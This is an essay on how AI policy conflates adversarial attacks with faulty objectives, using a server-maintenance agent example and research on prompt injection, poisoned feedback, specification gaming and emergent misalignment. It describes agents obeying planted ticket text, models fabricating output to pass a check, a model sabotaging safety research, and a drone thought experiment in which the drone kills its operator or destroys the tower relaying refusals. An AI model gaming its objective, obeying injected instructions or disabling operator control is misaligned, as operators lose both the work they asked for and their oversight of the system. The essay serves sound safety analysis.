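# How AI policy treats attacks and faulty objectives as one problem, and what that costs

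## Attacks on a system and errors in its objective

An adversarial attack is a deliberate act by someone with opposed aims that makes an AI system misbehave, through its inputs, training data or components. A specification failure is harm that arises without an attacker because the system's stated objective differs from its intended goal. The stated objective is whatever the makers train, score or instruct the system to achieve, and the intended goal is what the designers or operators wanted. Defence directives, security guidance and national AI strategies often use one term for both failures, such as "failure", "robustness" or "security risk".

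An attack on a system and an error in its objective can look identical from outside. Suppose a company has an AI agent maintain its few hundred servers. The agent is a language model with tools to read support tickets, run commands and install software. Some months later, an auditor finds that many of the servers lack security updates and have well-known vulnerabilities.

In version A, the operators told the agent to maximise uptime, the share of time the servers are running. Security updates force reboots and reboots cost uptime, so the agent skips the updates. (The case adapts an example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the cyber security agencies of five allied countries.)

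In version B, the operators gave the agent a sensible objective: install every security update within seven days, and otherwise keep the servers running. Then an outsider filed a support ticket with a line telling the agent to skip security updates until further notice, and the agent read the ticket and complied.

The auditor's list of missing updates is the same in both versions, and nothing on it shows which one happened.

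### Attacks

Version B is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads. The operators' instructions, the ticket and the output of every tool reach the model as one body of text, with no enforced boundary between instructions and information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) identifies this missing boundary as the root cause and contrasts it with traditional software, which keeps code and data strictly apart. The attacker doesn't need to change the agent's own instructions, only to write somewhere the agent will look, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or a ticket. A prompt injection differs from an ordinary misunderstanding because, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it, the outside text steers the agent although its source has "no legitimate authority to direct the system".

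*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose organisers designed 41 such situations with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. In one, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an email assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the day's summary. When the attack succeeded, the assistant did so and gave its user a summary that looked harmless. In Version B, too, nothing crashes, and the damage is an omission that is easy to miss.

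Older attacks do not require a language model. An attacker can alter an input so that a trained model makes an error; the altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, mentions stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs. An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

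### Errors in the objective

Version A is specification gaming, in which the agent achieves the stated objective in a way that defeats the intended goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The engineers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. No one had interfered with the arm, and the learning algorithm had worked well. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the task description. Specification gaming is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats the two terms as closely related, with reward hacking emphasizing exploitation of the scoring mechanism.

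A wrong objective can also cause damage outside the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and knocks over a vase in its way. The objective leaves the vase out, so breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's reward. The maintenance agent would have a similar side effect if it kept its own servers up by pushing their load onto another department's machines. In version A, the updates were part of the job the operators had in mind, so "gaming" seems a better label than "side effect", though the choice matters little.

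Specification gaming also occurs in reasoning models, not only in toy robots. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines gaming as an action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that developers or users did not intend. In one of the study's eight settings, a model had to work through a set of tasks and had information that a loose automatic check would grade its answers. One task came with an empty description file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty, looked at the checking code, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen. Every frontier model in the study, all from 2025, gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

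### A third kind

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. Suppose the company buys servers with an unfamiliar operating system, whose update tool prints "staged" when an update has been downloaded but not yet installed. The agent takes "staged" to mean installed, so the servers stay unpatched, even though the objective was sound and nobody attacked anything. Amodei and colleagues classify this kind of failure as a correct objective with insufficient training data, and their example is a cleaning robot that cleans a factory floor the way it learned to clean an office.

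An experiment shows the same separation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small grid worlds in which an agent moves around, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these worlds into text and tested language models in them. In the distribution-shift world, the reward and the hidden measure are identical, so there is nothing to game. GPT-5-mini still averaged about −34, where the best possible score is roughly 40. In one failed run, it wrongly decided it was level with the safe gap and walked into lava.

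"Robustness" means maintaining performance when conditions change, but writers disagree on which changes count. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, includes both unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make the system fail. A policy that requires robustness in that sense covers version B and the misread "staged". It may not cover version A, because the uptime agent behaves consistently under every condition anyone tries.

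### Two tests

Two questions distinguish an attack on a system from an error in its objective. The first is whether the harm would remain without the attacker. The second is whether it would remain if the system pursued its stated objective perfectly. The second question comes from Amodei and colleagues, who describe a wrong objective as one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

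| Case | Harm remains without the attacker? | Harm remains under perfect pursuit of the stated objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: told to maximise uptime | Yes | Yes |
| Version B: planted text in a ticket | No | No |
| Distribution shift: "staged" misread as installed | Yes | No |

The attacker in the first question is someone who makes the AI system misbehave, and the harm to count is the missing updates, so version A does not need an attacker. Unpatched servers are dangerous mainly because an intruder may later exploit them, but that intruder would have done nothing to the agent.

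The second question assumes that the stated objective is the one the operators gave. If the objective were "do whatever the tickets say", an agent pursuing it perfectly would obey the planted line, and version B would be a different kind of case. An agent perfectly pursuing the operators' objective would install the updates, because a stranger's ticket cannot change update policy.

The table leaves out one combination, in which the harm requires an attacker but would occur even if the system pursued its objective perfectly. This happens when someone finds and exploits a flaw in the objective.

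### The gap in symbols

Let R(a) be how good an action a is by the intended goal, and R′(a) its score under the stated objective. A system that optimises well picks the action a′ with the highest R′. There is a specification failure when R(a′) is low.

Suppose that in version A, the updates take one hour of reboots in a 30-day month, which has 720 hours. Under R′, which is uptime in percent, skipping the updates scores 100 and patching scores 99.9. The operators also care about uptime, but suppose they would give up 20 points of it to avoid a month with open security holes. Under R, skipping then scores 80 and patching still scores 99.9. The agent skips the updates because that scores higher under R′, and the operators lose almost 20 points under R.

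In version B the stated objective matches the goal, so skipping is worth 80 under both R′ and R. The agent skips anyway because the planted text has diverted it. Operators who watch the agent's score can therefore see it drop in version B, whereas in version A the score is highest while the servers are most exposed.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes judging whether R is poor by comparing it with R under a base policy, which is some ordinary way of doing the job. In the paper's traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving. For the servers, it could be the human administrators' record before the agent arrived.

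*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the gap formally. A pair of reward functions is hackable if the two functions rank some two behaviours in opposite orders, as happens with patching and skipping. An incomplete objective need not be hackable, though. Suppose a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, no change of plan can raise the stated reward while lowering the true one. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic (true value 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2), so the pair is hackable. Forgetting only the kitchen also becomes unsafe if the robot may choose at random among its plans, because Skalse and colleagues prove that every pair is then hackable unless one of the rewards is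 constant or both rank all behaviour the same way.

Better optimisation does not correct a faulty objective. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models directly on the visible reward and found that the reward rose while the hidden measure stayed the same or got worse.

### Why the remedies differ

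For version B, the operators would want to filter tickets for text that reads like a command, restrict who can change update policy, and train the model on injection attempts so that it resists them. Vassilev and colleagues describe many of these defences as empirical and limited, used because they appear to work and vulnerable to the next attack technique.

None of these measures addresses version A. The filter finds nothing because there is no hostile text. The access check passes because the authorised operators did give the instruction to maximise uptime. Hardening trains the agent to keep following its instructions, which are the problem.

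*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) compares protecting an AI system from accidents and attacks to protecting a message from noise and tampering. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals accidental noise, but an attacker who changes the message can compute a new checksum. To stop the attacker, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The comparison extends to errors in the objective, because neither method helps if the sender wrote the wrong message.

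So the operators in version A have to change the objective. They could stop counting planned reboots as downtime, and count any server with an overdue security update as down. Then they have to check whether the new wording captures what they want. *Singapore Consensus 2026* borrows two terms from engineering for these checks. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification meets the needs of the people it serves. The uptime agent passes verification but fails validation. A simple validation test would be to run the agent on spare machines with a critical update pending and see whether it installs the update. A better test would also look for new loopholes, such as the agent labeling updates "not applicable" so that none is ever overdue.

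Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly telling agents not to cheat reduced gaming substantially but did not end it.

Least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its job requires, helps in both versions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners urge it. If the agent cannot postpone a critical update for more than seven days without a human's approval, the servers get patched whether the agent was delaying to maximize uptime or following an attacker's instructions. The limit works because it restricts the action whatever the cause, so it also leaves the cause in place. An agent with the wrong objective will keep looking for permitted ways to pursue it.

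### Grouping, substitution and omission

A policy document can treat attacks and faulty objectives as one problem in different ways, some worse than others. The three example sentences below are invented.

Grouping means listing both failures under one term, as in "Programme managers shall assess AI systems for risk of failure, including adversarial manipulation and unintended behaviour." This isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who follows the sentence has to look for both failures and can still treat them differently. Siva Kumar and colleagues tabulate intentional and unintentional failures in a single document to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. A shared heading may even be the sensible choice for people who must patch several hundred servers within days.

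Substitution means prescribing the remedy for one failure to fix the other, as in this rule: "To prevent agents from pursuing unintended goals, operators shall filter external inputs and protect training data from tampering." The company in version A could comply fully, at some expense, and its agent would still skip updates. Policymakers could also make the reverse mistake by requiring a review of the agent's objective in response to planted tickets. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the objective, and the ticket queue would remain open to attackers.

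Omission means naming only one failure where both apply, as in this invented requirement: "Before deployment, the supplier shall submit a threat model covering all actors who could cause the system to malfunction." A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, with what aims, access and abilities. A complete and honest threat model for version A would not mention the uptime objective, because the people who wrote that objective are not attackers. A narrow scope alone is not omission. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy excludes design flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, which a reader can fairly expect of a catalogue of attacks. The invented requirement is different because it sets a condition for deployment, and a supplier who meets it may have checked for only one of the two failures.

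## How taxonomies draw the line, and cases that resist it

Most researchers who separate attacks on AI systems from errors in their objectives do so by asking whether someone meant the system to fail. This test of intent classifies the two versions of the server agent correctly. It is less useful when an attacker leaves the system with a wrong objective, or when the training process finds a system's weak points as efficiently as an attacker would.

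### Sorting by intent

Siva Kumar and colleagues, of Microsoft and Harvard, list eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to subvert the system to get a wrong answer, infer its private training data or steal the underlying algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

"Formally correct" presumably means that the outcome satisfies the objective the makers gave the system. Reward hacking fits that definition, and so do side effects such as the broken vase. The other four entries fit badly. For distribution shift, Siva Kumar and colleagues cite agents that learned to avoid lava in a simulated world and failed after researchers moved the lava slightly. That outcome isn't formally correct, because the agents were supposed to avoid lava and didn't. A classifier that misreads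 a photograph because of fog is also wrong, as is one that misreads a clear but difficult photograph. Incomplete testing fits worst because it is an omission by the makers rather than an outcome. It allows other failures, as when engineers defend a vision system against doctored stop signs and forget that wind can knock a sign down.

The definition also fits some of the attacks. In model stealing, an attacker sends a model many ordinary queries and builds a copy from the answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention an experiment that copied a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. Every answer may have been correct, even though together they were enough to copy the model. So in practice this taxonomy separates attacks from other failures by whether there is an adversary, and the phrase "formally correct" adds very little to the distinction.

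A lawyer might prefer to define an attack as unauthorised access. Siva Kumar and colleagues applied this definition to the eleven attacks on their list and concluded that seven violate no traditional notion of access or authorisation. For example, someone who adds noise to an X-ray image to change the diagnosis submits the image just as a legitimate user would. A policy using this definition would therefore miss those seven attacks.

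Lin and colleagues also sort by intent, with clearer definitions. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. A security problem requires something of value, an adversary who wants to damage or exploit it, and a weakness the adversary can use. They explicitly put specification errors and misaligned objectives under safety, but they also put software bugs and distribution shift there. Their scheme separates attacks clearly but groups faulty objectives with many other kinds of failure. The safety category includes both the uptime objective and the misread "staged", although only the first calls for a new objective.

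The OECD's *safety and security are not the same*, a guest post about incident reporting, applies the same division to real events. It classifies one incident as an accident, in which a traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and another as an attack, in which a trading agent transferred 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether, allegedly after someone entered fraudulent prompts.

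### Sorting by who harms whom

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) first distinguishes the two fields by what they try to protect. Safety work tries to keep the system from harming its surroundings, while security work tries to keep malicious outsiders from harming or exploiting the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), which proposes giving Chinese engineers separate words for safety and security, credits the same contrast to Bloomfield and Rushby and adds that it isn't a complete definition.

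The contrast describes two professions better than it classifies events. In version B, the person who wrote the ticket harmed the agent, which then harmed the servers, so the harm ran in both directions. Qi and colleagues accept this, treating the origin of such a chain as a security failure and the resulting damage as a safety problem. In Zhao's example, a carmaker argues that its self-driving system has a safeguard for every hazard the company has identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. Reviewers who think only of hazards may ask whether the list is complete but never ask for a threat model.

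Qi and colleagues also compare the threat models of the two fields. Security researchers assume an adversary, while safety researchers mostly study unintended harm. This difference explains some arguments about whether a safeguard works. Training language models to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, but people can get around it with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks. Critics reply that the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken model gives are too naive to be dangerous. A security researcher would still count the jailbreak as a failure, because the safeguard was supposed to prevent it. Qi and colleagues recommend judging such measures separately with and without an adversary, which seems right, since a single verdict on "effectiveness" would mislead one field or the other.

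### Malice and origin as separate questions

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues classified computer system faults from eight viewpoints. There would be 256 kinds of fault if every combination were possible, but they identified 31 likely ones. One viewpoint is whether a person introduced the fault with a malicious objective, and another is whether the fault lies inside the system or comes from outside. These can vary independently. For example, a developer who hides a Trojan horse in a program creates a malicious fault inside the system, while a cosmic ray that disturbs a chip is an external fault without malice.

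The scheme also covers faulty objectives. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as a departure from the system's intended function rather than from its written specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, which reveals what they call a specification fault. They warn that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". The uptime objective fits this description. The operators chose it deliberately and without malice, and may not have realised it was a mistake until the auditor arrived.

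In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) built a scheme to show what people mean by "safety" and "security". The letters stand for system, environment, malicious and accidental. When they mapped definitions from power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications onto it, they found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors. Engineers from two sectors could agree to the same "security" requirement and have different dangers in mind.

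Crossing malice with origin gives a grid with a place for each kind of trouble the server company might have.

| | The fault lies inside the system | The fault comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone meant harm | A developer hides a command that disables updates | Planted text in a ticket (version B) |
| No one meant harm | The uptime objective (version A) | An unfamiliar update tool prints "staged" |

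The grid improves on intent alone because it separates the uptime objective from the confusing update tool. But the right-hand column is complicated by a point from Avižienis and colleagues that an outside fault usually needs a vulnerability, which is an inside fault that lets it do harm. That vulnerability is typically an innocent mistake. Version B therefore belongs in two cells, because the planted text is malicious and external, while the agent's failure to distinguish tickets from orders is internal and not malicious.

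The company can do something about the vulnerability but very little about the attacker's intentions. In harder cases, then, it's more useful to ask whether the objective or something else needs repair than to ask where the fault came from.

### Poisoned preferences

Developers often train language models on human preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Suppose the server company trains its agent this way, and a hostile contractor among the annotators always picks the answer that postpones an update. The reward model learns to score postponement highly, so the agent leaves servers unpatched and earns a high reward for it.

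Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, carried out an attack of this kind with a secret trigger word. Their model refused harmful requests as usual unless the prompt contained the word. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes related ways an opponent can achieve the same goal: feeding false evidence into the training data, altering the stored labels, or changing the reward function directly.

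This case is an adversarial attack, because without the contractor there would be no harm, but it needs the same repair as a faulty objective. Dismissing the contractor would not stop the agent already in service from postponing updates. The company has to find and remove the false comparisons, then retrain both models. Watching the agent's reward won't reveal the problem, because the contractor corrupted that reward. A reviewer who compared the reward model's scores with what the operators want might well find it.

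### Whose instructions count

Lin and colleagues classify prompt injection as a security problem, and the writer of the planted ticket clearly meant harm. But they also observe that an overly trusting model is easier to manipulate, and they trace that trust to misaligned objectives, which they classify as a safety problem. On this second reading, the developers failed to specify whose instructions the model should follow.

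The readings are easier to compare without an attacker. Suppose a well-meaning employee pastes last year's notice, "Do not install updates this week," into a ticket as background. The agent reads it and skips this week's updates. The flaw is the same as in version B, although there was no attack.

Whether the objective is at fault now depends on what the operators told the agent about tickets. If they told it nothing, its instructions were incomplete, and adding a rule about authority is a reasonable repair. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) describes a model trained to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from tools. If the operators had already told the agent to treat tickets as information and never as orders, and it obeyed the notice anyway, the objective was sound and the agent failed to follow it.

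Prompt injection is an attack whenever someone plants the text, and missing rules about whose instructions the model should follow can contribute to it. Operators should write those rules, but they can't rely on them while the model has no enforced boundary between instructions and information. Most of the fixes are outside the objective, in measures such as least privilege, which limits the model to the access it needs.

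### Features that training rewarded

An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) complicates the view that adversarial examples are plain attacks. The researchers altered photographs so that a trained classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They then labelled each photograph with the classifier's mistaken answer and trained a new classifier on only these photographs. The new classifier still performed far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

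It could only have learned this from the alterations. They must have contained patterns that really do distinguish cats from dogs in natural photographs, although people don't notice them. The original classifier had relied on such patterns because its training rewarded accuracy and they made it more accurate, so the attacker was exploiting something the classifier had correctly learned.

In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern of this sort, so at least some adversarial examples are ordinary bugs.

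Where Ilyas and colleagues' explanation holds, the defence has to change what training rewards. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ that minimise the average loss L(θ; x, y) over images x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises the average of the largest loss that any small alteration δ could cause:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over small δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The second formula is a new stated objective. Qi and colleagues use adversarial training as their standard example of security thinking, which prepares for the worst an adversary could do. They note that adversarial training usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. The makers of a classifier that will never face an adversary may reasonably decide not to use it.

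The harm comes from an attacker, but the repair is largely a change of objective. The original objective served the intended goal well as long as nobody was altering images, so it would be unfair to call it a mistake.

The same recognition error can occur with or without deception. The OECD post describes a face-recognition system that fails to identify people with certain features as human, and then people who deliberately change their features so that a home security camera won't detect them. With deception, the post explains, preventing a recurrence depends on how easily people can change their features and how many know the trick. Neither factor would matter much when the system misidentifies people by accident.

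### An optimiser in the attacker's place

A reward model only approximates human preferences. If developers train a language model against it for too long, the reward keeps rising while people start to like the answers less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against those.

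One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The true score then followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. For small d the true score rises almost in proportion to d. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls after that, although the smaller reward model continues to give better marks.

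Optimising against a reward model closely resembles an attack. An attacker searches for images that a classifier gets wrong, and the optimisation process searches through answers and keeps the ones that the reward model overrates. But no one involved has opposed aims. The reward model is the stated objective, and pursuing it harder increases the damage, so this is a specification failure.

The reward model's own training makes this classification slightly less clear. The reward model may overrate these answers because they differ from the ones annotators saw when it was trained. This distribution shift then causes a specification failure for the language model that trains on the reward model's scores. Developers can collect comparisons of the new answers or stop the optimisation earlier.

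Engineers working on faulty objectives can also use methods from security. Qi and colleagues point out that developers usually train safety guardrails to do well on average over a fixed collection of examples, whereas security researchers try to limit the worst case. A reward model under heavy optimisation also needs some protection against the worst case, because the optimisation will push the system towards the reward model's errors, even if they are rare. It would therefore be a mistake to skip security methods because a system has no attackers.

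### Competing agents

Goodhart's law holds that a measure of success often becomes less reliable once people or machines optimise for it. Manheim studies the failures that occur when several agents optimise at once. His definition covers failures with or without malice, and his examples show why.

Some of these cases are accidents. Two automated sellers on Amazon used simple pricing rules that reacted to each other, which raised the price of an ordinary biology textbook to tens of millions of dollars. In Manheim's general model, the whole system has a threshold a. Each agent can raise a measure by less than a, so no agent can do damage alone, but together they exceed a, and every increase beyond that point harms the goal they were pursuing. If the threshold is 10 and two agents each add 6, both may have passed every test on their own. Fishing fleets in separate regions can wipe out a fish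 population in the same way when each sees only its own waters.

These accidents are specification failures in which the error is spread across several objectives that would each be harmless alone. Changing one agent's objective may not be enough to prevent them, so someone has to limit the agents' combined effect.

In other examples, one party exploits another. Some electricity markets use an optimiser that sets prices by published criteria. A power plant's owner can schedule maintenance so that the optimiser sets prices that favour the owner, and Manheim notes that Enron did this legally. The optimiser followed its criteria, and Enron did not tamper with it.

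Manheim expresses this kind of exploitation in symbols. The victim wants G_V but measures it imperfectly with M_V = G_V + X, where X is an irrelevant quantity. The opponent wants G_O and tries to raise M_O = G_O · X. If X is negative as often as it is positive, raising M_O does nothing for the opponent on average. But the victim keeps choosing situations where M_V is high, and X tends to be positive in those situations. Raising M_O then raises G_O as well, so the victim's own optimisation helps the opponent.

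The trick would stop working if the victim measured G_V alone and G_V had nothing to do with X. Exploitation like Enron's thus requires an opponent but is fixed by correcting the objective, a combination missing from the earlier table of tests. Enron's conduct meets the definition of an attack because its aims opposed the victim's and it acted deliberately, though the word may sound harsh for lawful trading.

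The Amazon sellers' case shows how little can separate an accident from an exploit. Manheim cites a blog post about the textbook, whose readers suggested that a buyer could abuse a similar pricing rule to get discounts. Replacing the rule would prevent both.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, giving malicious advice and writing that AI should enslave humans. This broad misbehaviour did not appear when the researchers kept the insecure code but had the users request it for a security class. In another variation, the misbehaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger.

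An attacker could slip examples of insecure code into a company's training data, and if the resulting behavior appeared only with a trigger, the company's usual tests might miss it. A careless company might also collect insecure code by accident. The finished models could be indistinguishable, so deciding whether there had been an attack would require records of where the data came from.

Later work found that a faulty objective can also lead to wider misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) introduced a model to known ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, including by trying to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable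 in those tasks, it still cheated on them, but much of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

In Betley and colleagues' experiment, the stated objective was to imitate the examples, and a system that did so perfectly would write insecure code and answer other questions normally. The model's broad misbehaviour went beyond that objective, so it isn't specification gaming. It's data poisoning if someone planted the examples, and otherwise it's closest to a distribution shift, because the model fails on questions unlike the ones in its training data. Either way, developers have to repair the training examples or change how they present them.

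### Two lines

It makes more sense to classify the hard cases by two separate questions, who caused the failure and what must be repaired, than to place them on a single scale from attack to faulty objective. Poisoned preferences, for example, are both an attack and a faulty objective in the full sense, so they don't belong halfway between the two.

The line between causes is fairly sharp, but it blurs when people provoke a system without really wanting to harm anyone. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. Siva Kumar and colleagues list Tay as a poisoning attack, while Qi and colleagues use it to illustrate a grey area, since casual users may feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. More often, the distinction is clear but it is not known which side a case falls on, as when a model misbehaves after training on insecure code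 of uncertain origin.

Classifying failures by the repairs they need is less tidy, because one failure can need several repairs. After the contractor's sabotage, for example, the company needs better control over its annotators as well as a new reward model.

Who caused a failure can matter a great deal to a court, while an engineer has to know what to repair. In the United States, as Qi and colleagues describe the law, a company that deployed a model with no guardrails could be liable for the harm that followed. If it had followed best practice and users broke through the guardrails, a court might find that the users' act severed the link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues add that the outcome is hard to predict because there is no settled best practice for defending language models against such attacks. A policy that sorts failures only by intent may not help the engineer.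 It would send the poisoned preferences to the security team, who could dismiss the contractor, close the case and leave the agent in service with the objective he gave it.

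## How defence documents define failure

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines failure regardless of whether anyone meant harm. The directive sets policy for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, and for some less autonomous ones. Under its glossary, a system fails when its intended functionality degrades or disappears, or when it cannot perform "as intended or designed".

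The glossary then lists causes of failure. It includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, poor communications and coding errors, all of which can occur without an enemy. It also includes enemy actions, namely cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing (faking one), decoys and other countermeasures. The last entry, unanticipated situations on the battlefield, is roughly distribution shift.

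Grouping the causes in one list does little harm on its own, but the list has no entry for an objective that is wrong from the start. "Coding errors" doesn't fit, because the code may carry out the objective exactly. "Human error" might cover the person who wrote the objective, though most readers of a weapons policy will probably think of the operator. A careful reader can add a wrong objective, since the causes are "not limited to" those listed, but a hurried reader will consider only the listed ones.

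The list is older than much of the research on specification gaming. The original directive of November 2012, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed nearly the same causes four years before Amodei and colleagues described the box-moving robot and the vase. When the department reissued the directive in 2023, its director of emerging capabilities policy, Michael Horowitz, told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. He said the timing came from a requirement that the department reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The 2023 drafters seem to have inherited the gap rather than chosen it.

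### "As intended or designed"

The word "or" in the definition allows two readings. On the broad reading, a system fails if it departs from either what people intended or its design. On the narrow reading, it fails only if it departs from both, just as someone who is "unable to read Greek or Latin" can read neither.

| Performs as designed? | Performs as intended? | Failure on the broad reading? | Failure on the narrow reading? |
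|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

A specification failure belongs in the second row. The server agent that skipped updates to maximise uptime followed its design but defeated what its operators wanted. Whether it "failed" depends on whether the reader judges it by its design or by what its operators wanted.

The drafters probably had neither reading in mind. "Intended or designed" looks like a legal pair that uses two words for one idea, and anyone who writes it that way assumes that the design captures the intention. The first half of the definition favours the broad reading because it mentions only intended functionality, but it counts the degradation or loss of that functionality, which a system with a wrong objective never had. Avižienis and colleagues avoided the difficulty by measuring failure against the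 intended function alone.

### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known military example of a system that works as designed but not as intended is a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. A simulated drone earned points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave or refused permission for each strike. In Hamilton's telling, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that transmitted the refusals.

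The society published these remarks in its summary of the conference, and news outlets around the world repeated them in early June. An Air Force spokesperson denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it, but that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

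The story is therefore not evidence of what any real drone has done, but it clearly illustrates specification gaming. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. An obedient drone scores 60, while one that kills the operator scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that score to 50, so obedience scores higher again, but a drone that destroys the tower still scores 100. The trainers could instead award points only for strikes the operator has approved. Killing the operator or destroying the tower would then gain the drone nothing, but it would now score more by doing whatever made the operator approve more strikes.

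An enemy could cause the same death by breaking into the drone's communications and marking the operator's position as a missile site. Encryption and tamper-proof hardware might stop that attack. But Hamilton's version involves no intruder, so both measures could work perfectly and the drone could still kill the operator to earn points.

### From the definition to the review

Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Hamilton's drone might not need that approval, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The glossary defines these as weapons "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, which seems to describe a drone that has to wait for permission. The exemption would depend on what the drone's makers intended, even though a faulty objective leads the drone to act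 against that intention. The directive's testing rules would still apply, since they also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

If the drone also has a fully autonomous mode, the officials do review it. Before development, they have to verify that the system design, "including system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms, and cybersecurity", minimises the probability and consequences of failures. Before fielding, they have to verify that the programme has implemented all three, along with cyber survivability and operational resilience, for the same purpose.

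The second criterion resembles the first but is worse, because it comes close to substitution. The first gives protective measures as examples of what a design should include, so reviewers can also ask about the rest of the design. The second mentions no other means of minimising failures, and most of the measures it lists protect a weapon against enemies. Of the listed measures, system safety, the discipline of finding hazards and removing them or reducing their risk, is the most likely to lead an engineer to the drone's scoring rule. A programme with excellent cybersecurity and a perfunctory safety analysis could present most of the list as proof that it had minimised failures.

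The fielding criterion also requires monitoring for changes in the operational environment, the data inputs and the way people use the weapon. This is a sensible precaution against distribution shift, but it would do little about Hamilton's drone, because the drone's scoring rule was wrong from the start and did not change.

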